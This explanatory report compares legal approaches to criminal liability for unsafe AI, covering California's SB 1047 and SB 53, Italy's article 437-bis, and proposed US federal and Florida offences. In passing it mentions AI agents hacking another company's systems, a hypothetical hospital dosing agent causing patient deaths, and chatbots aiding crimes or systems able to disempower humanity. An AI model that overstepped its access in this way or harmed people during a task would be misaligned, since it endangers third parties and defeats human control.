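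The same text banned developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable a critical harm, but the penalties were civil. From 2026 the state could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could also order the company to shut it down or delete it.

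An officer could still have faced a perjury charge over an unsafe release, but only for falsely certifying compliance. The certificate covered the whole section, including the release ban, so an officer who knew that the company had released an unreasonably dangerous model could not truthfully sign it. An officer who admitted the violation would have exposed the company to a fine but would not have committed perjury.

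### What perjury requires

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating, under oath or penalty of perjury, something important that he knows to be false. Section 126 sets the punishment at two, three or four years in custody. In *People v. Von Tiedeman* (1898), the California Supreme Court said that a false statement is not perjury if the person who made it believed it was true.

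Section 125 complicates this by treating an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An officer could have been at risk for flatly certifying that the company had followed every rule without checking or having any real belief about it. Explaining what they had checked and what remained uncertain would have been much safer.

### Could developers have gone to jail for failing to foresee misuse?

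The start-up investor Y Combinator made the best-known claim about the clause. In a letter that about 140 start-ups reportedly signed, it warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their products, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim in *SB 1047*, warning that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the regulator could be jailed for perjury.

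Wiener (2024) replied to both firms on 1 July. He called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" and said that perjury requires an intentional lie. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," he wrote, and neither are incorrect predictions about how a model will perform.

Wiener was right on this point and Y Combinator was wrong. An officer who certified that a model could not help anyone make a nerve agent, and honestly believed it, would not be guilty of perjury if a later attack proved the certificate wrong. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officer knew about the danger when signing. Wiener's account leaves out section 125, but it covers people who claim to know something they do not, which is a form of dishonesty rather than a failure of foresight.

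He was less accurate about civil liability. He wrote that the state could sue only after a catastrophe, but the text published two days later allowed fines for violations that had harmed nobody.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied in August with a better argument. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" but said California's test was wilfulness, meaning that the person acted willingly and knew the relevant facts. This correction makes little practical difference, because the prosecutor must still prove that the officer knew the statement was false. The firm's stronger point was that officers had to certify the "magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, which is a matter of judgement. Officers would worry about being prosecuted for leaving out some remote disaster, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less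 informative.

Other critics objected that the bill asked people to swear to predictions. Lengerich, an opponent quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, said perjury makes sense for statements about the past but not for interpretations of future risk. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* pointed out that even leading researchers disagree about which protections against misuse are "appropriate", so a developer could not easily know whether it had complied.

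These objections are fair criticisms of the drafting, but the flaws they identify make a conviction less likely. When experts disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a prosecutor will struggle to prove that an officer knew it was inadequate. The main danger for honest officers was the expense and worry of an investigation, which could have deterred some of them even if no jury would have convicted.

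The July text also required statements about the past, which are well suited to perjury charges. Suppose the chief executive in the hospital example had to sign a similar certificate. (SB 1047 would probably not have applied, because two deaths are not mass casualties and few hospital suppliers spend $100 million on training a model.) If she wrote that she had reviewed the test results when she had seen only a green tick, she would be lying about something she had done. If she wrote that she had relied on a colleague's summary, the certificate would be true and she would not have committed perjury, even though two patients died. If she had read about the 3 dangerous doses in the report but certified that testing had found none, the report would show that the certificate was false, and a prosecutor would need to prove only that she had read the report.

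Andreessen Horowitz also complained that software developers had never had to certify the risks of their products under penalty of perjury, "even before those products are made commercially available". But by then the bill required certification only after release. The general idea wasn't new either, since executives of listed companies already certify their financial reports under threat of criminal penalties.

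### The August amendments

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August 2024. Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for some of them in a July letter to the Assembly, which said it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes (Anthropic, 2024).

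| Change in August | Had Anthropic asked for it? |
|---|---|
| Perjury removed | Yes, in a list of "minor changes" |
| Certifications became "statements of compliance", sent to the Attorney General | No, though it had asked to stop filing documents with the proposed regulator |
| Frontier Model Division dropped and some of its powers given to an existing agency | Yes, but it wanted the agency to have a much smaller role |
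| "Reasonable assurance" replaced by "reasonable care" | Partly; it objected to the first standard and wanted the quality of a company's protocol to count in judging reasonable care |
| Fines limited to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk | Partly; it also wanted the state to act against false safety statements before any harm occurred |
| Uniform pricing rules removed | Yes |
| Binding rules for auditors | No |

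Legislators did not grant several of Anthropic's other requests. The company had wanted 15 days to report safety incidents instead of 72 hours, narrower protection for whistleblowers, and no duty on cloud companies to check the identity of large customers. In a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own proposal and the original. Anthropic thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but was not certain.

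Anthropic's influence on the removal of the perjury clause is easy to exaggerate. It asked for the removal in one line near the end of a seven-page letter, and its second letter did not mention perjury. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the clause much more loudly. Calvin wrote that the amendments were meant to address the concerns of people in industry, universities and open-source development. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it. Wiener most likely gave up a clause he considered widely misunderstood in order to save the rest of the bill. The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate the next day.

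Removing the clause did not necessarily make it legal to lie. Calvin said the new statements fell under existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies. One such law, section 115 of the Penal Code, makes it a felony to knowingly file a false "instrument" in a public office. A court would have had to decide whether a statement of compliance counted as an instrument, so section 115 was a less certain threat than perjury.

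The bill's penalties for lying became weak. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a fine from a developer only if a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. If an officer falsely stated that the company had completed its tests, but no harm or imminent threat resulted, the state could seek a court order but not that fine. This gave the industry more than Anthropic had requested.

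The change to "reasonable care" also mattered. The July text had required protocols that gave "reasonable assurance", though not certainty, that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concluded that the new wording probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

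The new standard would have removed part of the objection to perjury, because an officer would have certified mainly what the company had done, not how a model would behave. Wiener could have kept perjury for false statements about a short list of facts, such as which tests the company had run and the results. Such a clause would have been easier to defend politically and to enforce, though Y Combinator might have opposed it just as strongly.

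### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill no longer included the threat of prison, and his veto message did not rely on it. He mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

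Newsom said California should not wait for a catastrophe before protecting the public, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. His point about high-risk settings applies well to the hospital example, where a fairly small system could kill patients. It is less convincing as a reason to reject rules for the largest models, because legislators could have regulated hospital software separately.

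Removing the perjury clause did not save SB 1047 from Newsom's veto. The change may have helped the bill pass the Assembly, but no one can know whether he would have cited the clause as another reason to reject the bill had it stayed in.

### A model bill with broader criminal penalties

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed using criminal law more directly. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous AI systems and set criminal penalties for some violations.

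A licensing system makes an offence easier to define. To convict someone of releasing a model without a licence, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the model was unreasonably dangerous, only that the company lacked a required licence. The legislature could still require proof that the defendant knew this. But an agency would have to decide in advance which models were safe enough, and Anthropic argued in its July letter that nobody yet understood the field well enough to set such rules. SB 1047 never required a licence, so its drafters would have had to base a crime of unsafe release on a vague phrase such as "unreasonable risk". Federal legislators returned to criminal penalties in 2026.

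### The laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but none of these laws makes unsafe release a crime. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), also Wiener's bill, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

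SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Amendments lowered the cap from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. They also exempted statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances from the ban on false or misleading statements. An officer who honestly but carelessly gives wrong information could therefore still expose the company to a fine, but would not risk prison.

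Anthropic endorsed SB 53, preferring its disclosure rules to what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's SB 1047. But SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state fine a large developer for making a materially false statement about its safety practices, or for breaking its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. In the hospital example, a comparable law would let the state fine the company, before any patient died, for hiding the 3 dangerous doses.

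New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with civil penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, dropped the ban, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois' SB 315 does not make unsafe release a crime either.

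SB 53's fines are small for the companies involved. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and the company pays it, not the executive who approved the release. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm.

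## What AI safety crimes were proposed or enacted in 2026?

Italy made it a crime in 2026 to leave safeguards or human oversight out of certain AI systems if this endangers people, even if nobody is harmed. In the United States, two senators proposed punishing people who run or build AI agents that hack computers, and two other members of Congress proposed up to 20 years in prison for developing a superintelligent system. Florida's attorney general called for criminal penalties on companies whose AI products help people commit crimes. Only the Italian offence is known to have become law by December 2026.

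### Italy's article 437-bis

The offence in Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code took effect on 30 September 2026 as part of Legislative Decree 160. A year earlier, Parliament had passed a general law on AI that authorised the government to create such an offence. According to Key4biz's *Deepfake, sanzioni per le aziende*, Justice Minister Carlo Nordio argued that legislators have to anticipate how people might abuse a new technology because criminal law is not retroactive.

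The article contains four offences, which Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* summarises:

1. Someone intentionally omits human oversight or the technical safeguards required for designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk AI system. The sentence is one to five years in prison.
2. Someone alters a high-risk system. The sentence is two to six years.
3. Someone commits the first offence through gross negligence. The sentence is lower by between a sixth and a third, which gives a range of 8 months to 4 years and 2 months.
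4. Someone who uses a high-risk system professionally intentionally omits human oversight.

In each case the conduct must endanger life or safety. If it endangers the security of the state, the sentence rises to between two and eight years for intentionally omitting safeguards and between three and ten years for altering a system.

The first offence requires *dolo*, which lawyers usually translate as "intent" but which also includes foreseeing a result and accepting it. The first court in the ThyssenKrupp case found this form of *dolo*. An executive who knew that a safeguard was missing, and went ahead knowing it might endanger patients, could therefore be guilty without wanting to endanger anyone. This is close to what American law calls recklessness.

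The government softened the offence before enacting it. The explanatory report in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) treated professional users like designers and producers, so a hospital manager could have gone to prison for gross negligence. Under the final version, a manager who deliberately left the agent running unsupervised overnight could be guilty, but a nurse who carelessly missed an alarm could not.

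The draft also set a maximum sentence of eight years for endangering the public, which the final version cut to five. Endangering a whole city with an AI system now carries the same maximum as endangering a single patient, which is hard to justify.

### Which systems does it cover?

The article applies only to systems that are high-risk under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that a system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale, or a safety component of such a product. It can also serve a listed purpose, such as critical infrastructure, recruitment or access to essential services, though the Act exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk.

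Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of a system that adjusts traffic lights itself, which is high-risk because a malfunction could endanger people. A system that only analyses traffic is not high-risk. The agent in the hospital example almost certainly is, because software that controls drug delivery is a medical device and normally needs an outside assessment.

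Many high-risk systems are unlikely to lead to a prosecution. Rinaldini mentions companies that use AI to screen job applicants, and Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* describes a hypothetical bank that uses AI to make important decisions. Both systems may be high-risk, but rejecting a job or loan application rarely endangers anyone's life or safety.

General-purpose models, by contrast, may be dangerous without being high-risk in the legal sense, and the AI Act has separate rules for them. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent, article 437-bis would probably not cover the developer unless the developer had also built the model into a high-risk system. The Italian offence is therefore much better suited to the hospital example than to the catastrophes that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

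The offence also took effect before many of the duties it refers to. Mondaq notes that the EU has postponed the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for standalone software and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, a developer could argue that no law required the safeguard it left out, or even that its system is not yet legally high-risk. A prosecutor would reply that the decree has its own starting date and that EU rules on medical devices already require manufacturers to control known hazards. That reply seems strong for drug pumps but is weaker for a standalone system that no other safety law covers, and Italian courts may hesitate to convict anyone over such a system before the end of 2027.

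### How much danger is enough?

A missing safeguard is not a crime under article 437-bis unless it endangers somebody. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI*, the government had to require "concrete danger" under the 2025 law, meaning a real danger in the particular case. The draft used the same phrase, but Libero's *Arriva il reato di intelligenza artificiale insicura* quotes the final text as referring only to "danger".

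The government had no authority to create a broader offence than Parliament had allowed, so a prosecutor's argument that the government deliberately lowered the standard should fail. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* also reads the final article as requiring concrete danger, and says the prosecutor must prove that the omission caused that danger.

That is still much easier to prove than causing a death. If the fatal doses in the hospital example were below the deleted limit, the engineer's deletion would be irrelevant to a homicide charge. But it exposed every patient on the pumps to larger doses, and a prosecutor could rely on that danger. If a nurse had noticed the missing limit before anyone connected a pump to a patient, the danger might never have become concrete.

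### The older workplace offence

The new article follows article 437, which punishes anyone who intentionally fails to install equipment or signs meant to prevent disasters or accidents at work, or who removes or damages them. Italian prosecutors used article 437 alongside homicide charges in the ThyssenKrupp case. The explanatory report says the two offences have a similar structure, but they differ in important ways.

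| | Article 437 | Article 437-bis |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects against | Disasters and accidents at work | Dangerous failures of high-risk AI systems |
| Danger | Not mentioned in the text | Required |
| Carelessness | Not covered; article 451 separately punishes some careless omissions, with up to one year in prison | Covered if grossly negligent, with more than four years in prison possible |
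| Prison for the basic offence | 6 months to 5 years | 1 to 5 years |
| If an accident happens | 3 to 10 years | No specific increase |

Article 437 is easier to prove in one respect, because it does not require evidence that the missing equipment endangered anyone. Article 437-bis covers carelessness more broadly. It does not increase the penalty if an accident occurs, so prosecutors would have to charge homicide or injury separately if a patient died or was hurt.

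The government took the gross negligence standard from a 2017 law on medical errors. It wanted to punish only glaring failures, because AI is developing quickly and national, European and international technical standards overlap. Rinaldini worries that judges could interpret gross negligence so broadly that it becomes strict liability in practice, and that cautious companies might leave the market. This concern is reasonable for failures nobody could have predicted, but less convincing when a company's own tests have revealed the fault.

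### Who would be guilty in the hospital example?

If the chief executive read about the 3 dangerous doses and knew the limit was gone, an Italian prosecutor could charge her with the intentional offence. The prosecutor would have to show she accepted the danger, and her lawyers would argue she sincerely believed the agent was safe. Even if that defence succeeded, she might still be guilty of gross negligence.

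If she saw only a green tick, gross negligence would be the natural charge. Studio Cataldi suggests that judges should examine whether the person could have known about the risk, whether they ignored warning signs and whether they could have prevented it. Italian negligence law generally asks what a careful person in the same position would have found out, so she could not rely on a rule like the one that protected the optometrist in *Rose*. But a court might decide that trusting a colleague's summary was ordinary carelessness, which the article does not punish.

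The safety lead and the engineer could cite the 2025 law, which required the government to consider how much control a person actually had over the system. This should protect a safety lead who could only write memos. It would help the engineer less, because they deleted the limit themselves, though on someone else's instructions.

It is also unclear whether the engineer who deleted the dose limit altered a system or helped the company omit a safeguard, which carries a lighter sentence. Helping to omit a safeguard seems closer, because the engineer removed the limit before release. The explanatory report describes the alteration offence as a way to punish outsiders who have no lawful control of the system, and Open describes it as tampering with a system that was originally sound. A hacker who deleted the limit at the hospital would be a clearer example of alteration.

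Under article 6 of the Code, an offence counts as committed in Italy if any part of the conduct, or its result, took place there. An executive at a Californian company who approved sales to a hospital in Milan could therefore face charges in Italy, although bringing her there for trial could be difficult.

### The company's liability

A company can be liable too if one of its managers or staff commits the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's examples of an advantage are saving money on safety checks and getting a product to market sooner. Removing the dose limit to meet a sales date would fit the second example well.

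The fine is between 600 and 1,000 "quotas", units whose value a judge sets according to the company's finances. A quota is usually worth €258 to €1,549, so the fine would be about €155,000 to €1.55 million. A large AI developer could easily afford that, but the court can also suspend or revoke licences, exclude the company from subsidies, and ban it from advertising or from contracting with public bodies. Most Italian hospitals are public, so a ban on public contracts could cost a hospital supplier far more than the fine. The decree does not let the court ban the company from operating altogether.

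Rinaldini points out that a company can be liable under Italian law even if nobody identifies the individual offender. This could matter a great deal in AI cases, because so many people work on one system. A prosecutor might therefore win a conviction against the company without ever charging an executive. A company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective compliance programme, so Italian law, unlike section 250 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act, gives companies a reason to document their safety decisions.

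### The AI Agent Accountability Act

US federal hacking law requires proof that a person intended to enter or damage a computer, which would make it hard to prosecute anyone at OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In early October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to change this. According to MeriTalk, their AI Agent Accountability Act would create liability for both operators and developers of AI agents.

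An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent to break in. If this law were in force and OpenAI's agents attacked another company, prosecutors could easily show that the staff knew they were running the agents. The dispute would be about recklessness, and OpenAI's earlier incidents would be strong evidence that it knew the risk. Congress could not apply the law to the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

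The word "recklessly" needs careful drafting. As MeriTalk describes the offence, the agent acts recklessly, but no court has found that software can consciously take a risk. A judge would probably ask whether the operator was reckless. If the judge instead asked whether a human who behaved like the agent would have been reckless, a small business that bought an agent to manage its invoices could be guilty without having had any reason to expect the attack.

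A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or "had reason to know", that the agent could hack. This looks like a negligence crime, because a developer could be convicted without realising either that the agent could hack or that the safeguards were inadequate.

"Reason to know" is still slightly narrower than "should have known". Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, a person has reason to know a fact if he already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. "Should know" can also include facts he had a duty to find out. If courts applied this distinction, a developer that never tested its agent's hacking ability, and had no other warning, might escape liability, much as it might under *Rose* in England.

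Courts might narrow the phrase further. In *United States v. Saffo* (2000), a case about chemicals used to make illegal drugs, a federal appeals court treated "reasonable cause to believe" as close to actual knowledge. The Supreme Court has also been reluctant to read a negligence standard into federal crimes. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), it overturned a conviction for making threats because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would understand the defendant's words. But the statute in *Elonis* did not specify a mental state. If Congress wrote "had reason to know" into a new offence, courts would have much less freedom to require a more culpable mental state.

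This debate may have little practical importance for the largest developers. They test their models' hacking skills before release and often publish the results, so they plainly know about those skills. A trial would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable, which is as open to dispute as "unreasonable risk" was in SB 1047. The company would argue that it followed normal industry practice, and the prosecutor would argue that the whole industry was careless. Ordinary negligence is a low standard for sending someone to prison, and the offence would be easier to justify if it required gross negligence or listed the necessary safeguards.

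Murphy said the bill would force "the heads of big AI companies" to develop responsibly or face prison. Whether it would depends partly on who counts as a developer. If the term means only the company, a prosecutor would need another rule, such as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, to convict the chief executive. If it includes anyone who helps build an agent, junior engineers could be prosecuted over missing safeguards they had no power to add. The Deepwater Horizon prosecutors lost their charges under the ship officers' statute because of similar uncertainty about whom it covered.

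The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to stop hacking offences by operators and developers. A prosecutor could get a court order more easily than a conviction, and the order could stop a dangerous test before the agents reached anyone else's computers.

Like the existing hacking law, the bill would not cover the deaths in the hospital example. Hawley has said that companies should be responsible if an agent crashes an emergency room, but the offences MeriTalk describes would cover such a crash only if the agent got in by hacking.

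### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who attempted to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could receive up to 20 years in prison. An offending organisation would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

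Their definition of superintelligence covers two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

As with a ban on possessing a weapon, the prosecutor would not have to prove that the system harmed or endangered anyone. The 20-year maximum is lower than the Atomic Energy Act's penalty for knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon, which is 25 years to life, although Sanders and Casar say it is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A 20-year maximum does apply to people who help a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme.

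The comparison is also weak on proof. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon by its use of atomic energy and its purpose, and a person building one will normally know what it is. An AI developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained and tested the model, so it could develop a banned system by accident. Because the maximum sentence is so long, a court following *Staples* would probably require proof that the defendant knew about the capabilities that made the system illegal. An executive who stopped after discovering those capabilities should then avoid conviction, but one who kept training the model could be convicted.

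Critics could reasonably object that the definition is too vague. The first part does not specify whether the system must match an average person or a leading expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. Current models outperform most people on many written tests but still fail at some ordinary jobs, so a prosecutor and a developer could each list convincing examples for their side. "Easily" is also vague, because the developer would have to predict what other people could do with the model. In the second part, "undermining" the government could describe anything from a coup to an effective disinformation campaign.

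Due process under the Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and not leave prosecutors free to decide that for themselves. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that referred to a "serious potential risk" of injury. However, the Court objected mainly to making judges imagine a typical version of each crime, and it did not reject laws that require juries to assess the risk of what a defendant actually did. A knowledge requirement would also help Sanders and Casar, because a person who knows he is building a banned system can hardly claim that he lacked notice.

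The objection is strong, but better drafting could answer much of it. Congress could let the new agency list the tests and scores that make a system superintelligent, and punish only people who kept developing a model after they knew it had met those criteria. The pause would be easier to enforce if Congress defined it by the computing power used in training, which a company can measure in advance. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that a person knowingly started or continued a prohibited training run. Such a rule could cover an engineer who obeyed a manager's order to keep the run going, and a 20-year maximum seems excessive for someone that junior.

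Both federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

### Florida and other countries

In September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said he would push for criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal could address the main problem in his investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, which is that the state's existing law on aiding a crime requires intent.

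The most important part of any new law would be the state of mind it requires for a conviction. A company that knew its chatbot was helping users plan violence and chose not to fix it would deserve punishment far more than one whose filters failed once. Without a state-of-mind requirement, a company could be guilty because a murderer had asked its chatbot for directions. A law that penalized only companies would not send any executives to prison. Florida's next regular legislative session starts in March 2027.

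Italy appears to be unusual in having a general offence about unsafe AI. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on fines but lets member countries add criminal penalties, so others could copy Italy. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also relies mainly on administrative fines, of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 takes a narrower approach. It criminalises making or supplying AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Because the offence depends on what the tool was designed for, prosecutors do not have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. That makes the offence relatively easy to define, but an offence of this type would not cover a company that carelessly released a useful product.

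### The offences compared

| Who is liable | For what | State of mind | Is harm needed? | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: people who design, train, produce or market high-risk AI | Omitting safeguards or human oversight | Intent, including accepting the danger | No, but danger is | 5 years; 8 if state security is endangered | In force |
| Italy: the same people | The same omissions | Gross negligence | No, but danger is | 4 years 2 months; 6 years 8 months if state security is endangered | In force |
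| Italy: anyone who alters high-risk AI | Altering the system | Intent | No, but danger is | 6 years; 10 if state security is endangered | In force |
| Italy: professional users | Omitting human oversight | Intent | No, but danger is | Not reported | In force |
| Italy: companies | An article 437-bis offence by managers or staff in the company's interest or to its advantage | Depends on the individual offence | No, but danger is | About €1.55 million, plus bans | In force |
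| US: operators of AI agents | Running an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Knowledge of running it, plus recklessness | Yes, damage or loss | Prison, length not reported | Proposed |
| US: developers of AI agents | Failing to add reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knowledge or reason to know of the hacking capability | Unclear | Prison, length not reported | Proposed |
| US: anyone, including companies | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking the pause | Not specified; probably knowledge | No | 20 years; "corporate death penalty" for organisations | Proposed |
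| Florida: technology companies | Selling AI that aids or abets a crime | Not specified | A crime by a user, though not necessarily an injury | Not specified | Announced as a plan |

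## What happens when executives must sign for safety?

Legislators can require a named executive to sign a statement about safety, and punish her if she knows it is false, instead of making unsafe release a crime. The heads of American listed companies have had to sign for their accounts this way since 2002, though prosecutors have seldom charged them with signing falsely. Related rules make managers personally responsible for certain decisions at British banks, for information at online services, and for reporting defects at American nuclear suppliers.

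### What a signature adds

Certification settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Without it, investigators of the deaths in the hospital example would have to work out from emails and minutes who had decided on the release. If the law had required the chief executive to sign for the release, they could start with her signature.

An executive who could go to prison for a false statement also has a strong reason to check it before she signs it. She usually does this by having the people below her sign statements about their own work, which American lawyers call sub-certifications. Neither Congress nor the financial regulator requires them, but they can protect an honest executive by showing why she believed what she signed. If one of them reports a problem, it is also evidence that she was told about it.

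A false certification is easier to prove at trial than manslaughter. The prosecutor must show that the statement was untrue and that the signer knew it, rather than how large the risk was and that the release caused the deaths. The false statements in Stewart Parnell's peanut certificates and Cruise's crash report were easy to prosecute for the same reason. But a company that tells the truth about a dangerous product can't be punished this way, because it has made no false statement.

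| Regime | Who is personally liable | For what | State of mind | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certifying a financial report that breaks the rules | Knowledge or wilfulness | 10 years, or 20 if wilful |
| UK banking, section 36 | Senior managers | A decision that makes the bank fail | Awareness of the risk, plus very poor conduct | 7 years |
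| UK Online Safety Act, section 110 | A senior manager the company has named | The company's failure to answer the regulator properly | Failure to take all reasonable steps | None for not answering; 2 years for false or destroyed information |
| US nuclear rules, Part 21 | Directors and responsible officers | Failing to report a dangerous defect | Wilfulness | 2 years |

### Signing for the accounts

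Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no important falsehood or misleading omission.

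They must also state that they have designed internal controls to bring important information to them and have evaluated those controls within the past 90 days. This would be the most useful part to copy for AI, because a chief executive who had arranged to see only a passing result could hardly certify that she had a system for telling her when tests revealed danger.

Section 906 adds the criminal penalties. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million. In *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, Walpin doubts that anyone can tell knowing violations from willful ones, because an officer who knows that a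 certificate breaks the rules will usually also know that signing it is illegal. He expects prosecutors to offer the lower maximum to defendants who plead guilty.

The heading of section 906 refers to a "failure" to certify, but the section's penalties apply only to people who do certify. In a letter to Senator Joe Biden, the section's main author, the Justice Department said prosecutors could use another statute against an officer who wilfully refused to sign (reprinted in Congressional Record, 2003). An AI law should deal with refusal expressly, or an executive who knew the truth was damaging might not sign.

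The best-known defendant was Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Several of his finance executives had pleaded guilty, but in June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him of all three dozen charges, including false certification. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought prosecutors had brought too many charges, which left jurors with a 37-page verdict form.

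The case against Scrushy mainly lacked proof that he knew the accounts were false. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and his signature proved only that he had vouched for the accounts. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof was lower, found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, a legal comment written soon after the Act passed, had argued that reckless certification should be a crime too. That would cover an executive who signed despite warnings that the figures were wrong.

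No official count of section 906 prosecutions seems to exist. Madigan found in *SOX* that only a handful of cases under the whole Act had reached court in its first four years. One reason is that prosecutors who can prove fraud do not need the certificate. Michael Baker, the chief executive of the medical device company ArthroCare, received 20 years in prison in 2017 for a fraud that cost investors more than $750 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2014) listed charges of conspiracy, wire fraud, securities fraud and false statements, but none under section 906.

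The civil record is harder to excuse, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise officers for negligent certifications as well as dishonest ones. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against executives between 2020 and 2024, most of whom ran small companies. It brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 financial year alone. In more than twenty years, the SEC had apparently brought only one case based solely on a knowingly false certificate, and none based solely on negligence. Steinberg and Steinberg (2025), in the full study, also titled *Unflexed Muscle*, call enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent". An AI certificate would have the same weakness if its enforcer were reluctant to pursue large developers.

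### The map of responsibilities

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people in Britain complained that senior bankers could blame any disastrous decision on a committee or a colleague. The Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, was designed to prevent this. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how those responsibilities fit together and who reports to whom. The map is meant to ensure that someone is responsible for every part of the business.

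If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can use these documents to find the manager in charge and ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent it. They can fine managers or ban them from the industry, but they cannot imprison anyone for failing to take those steps.

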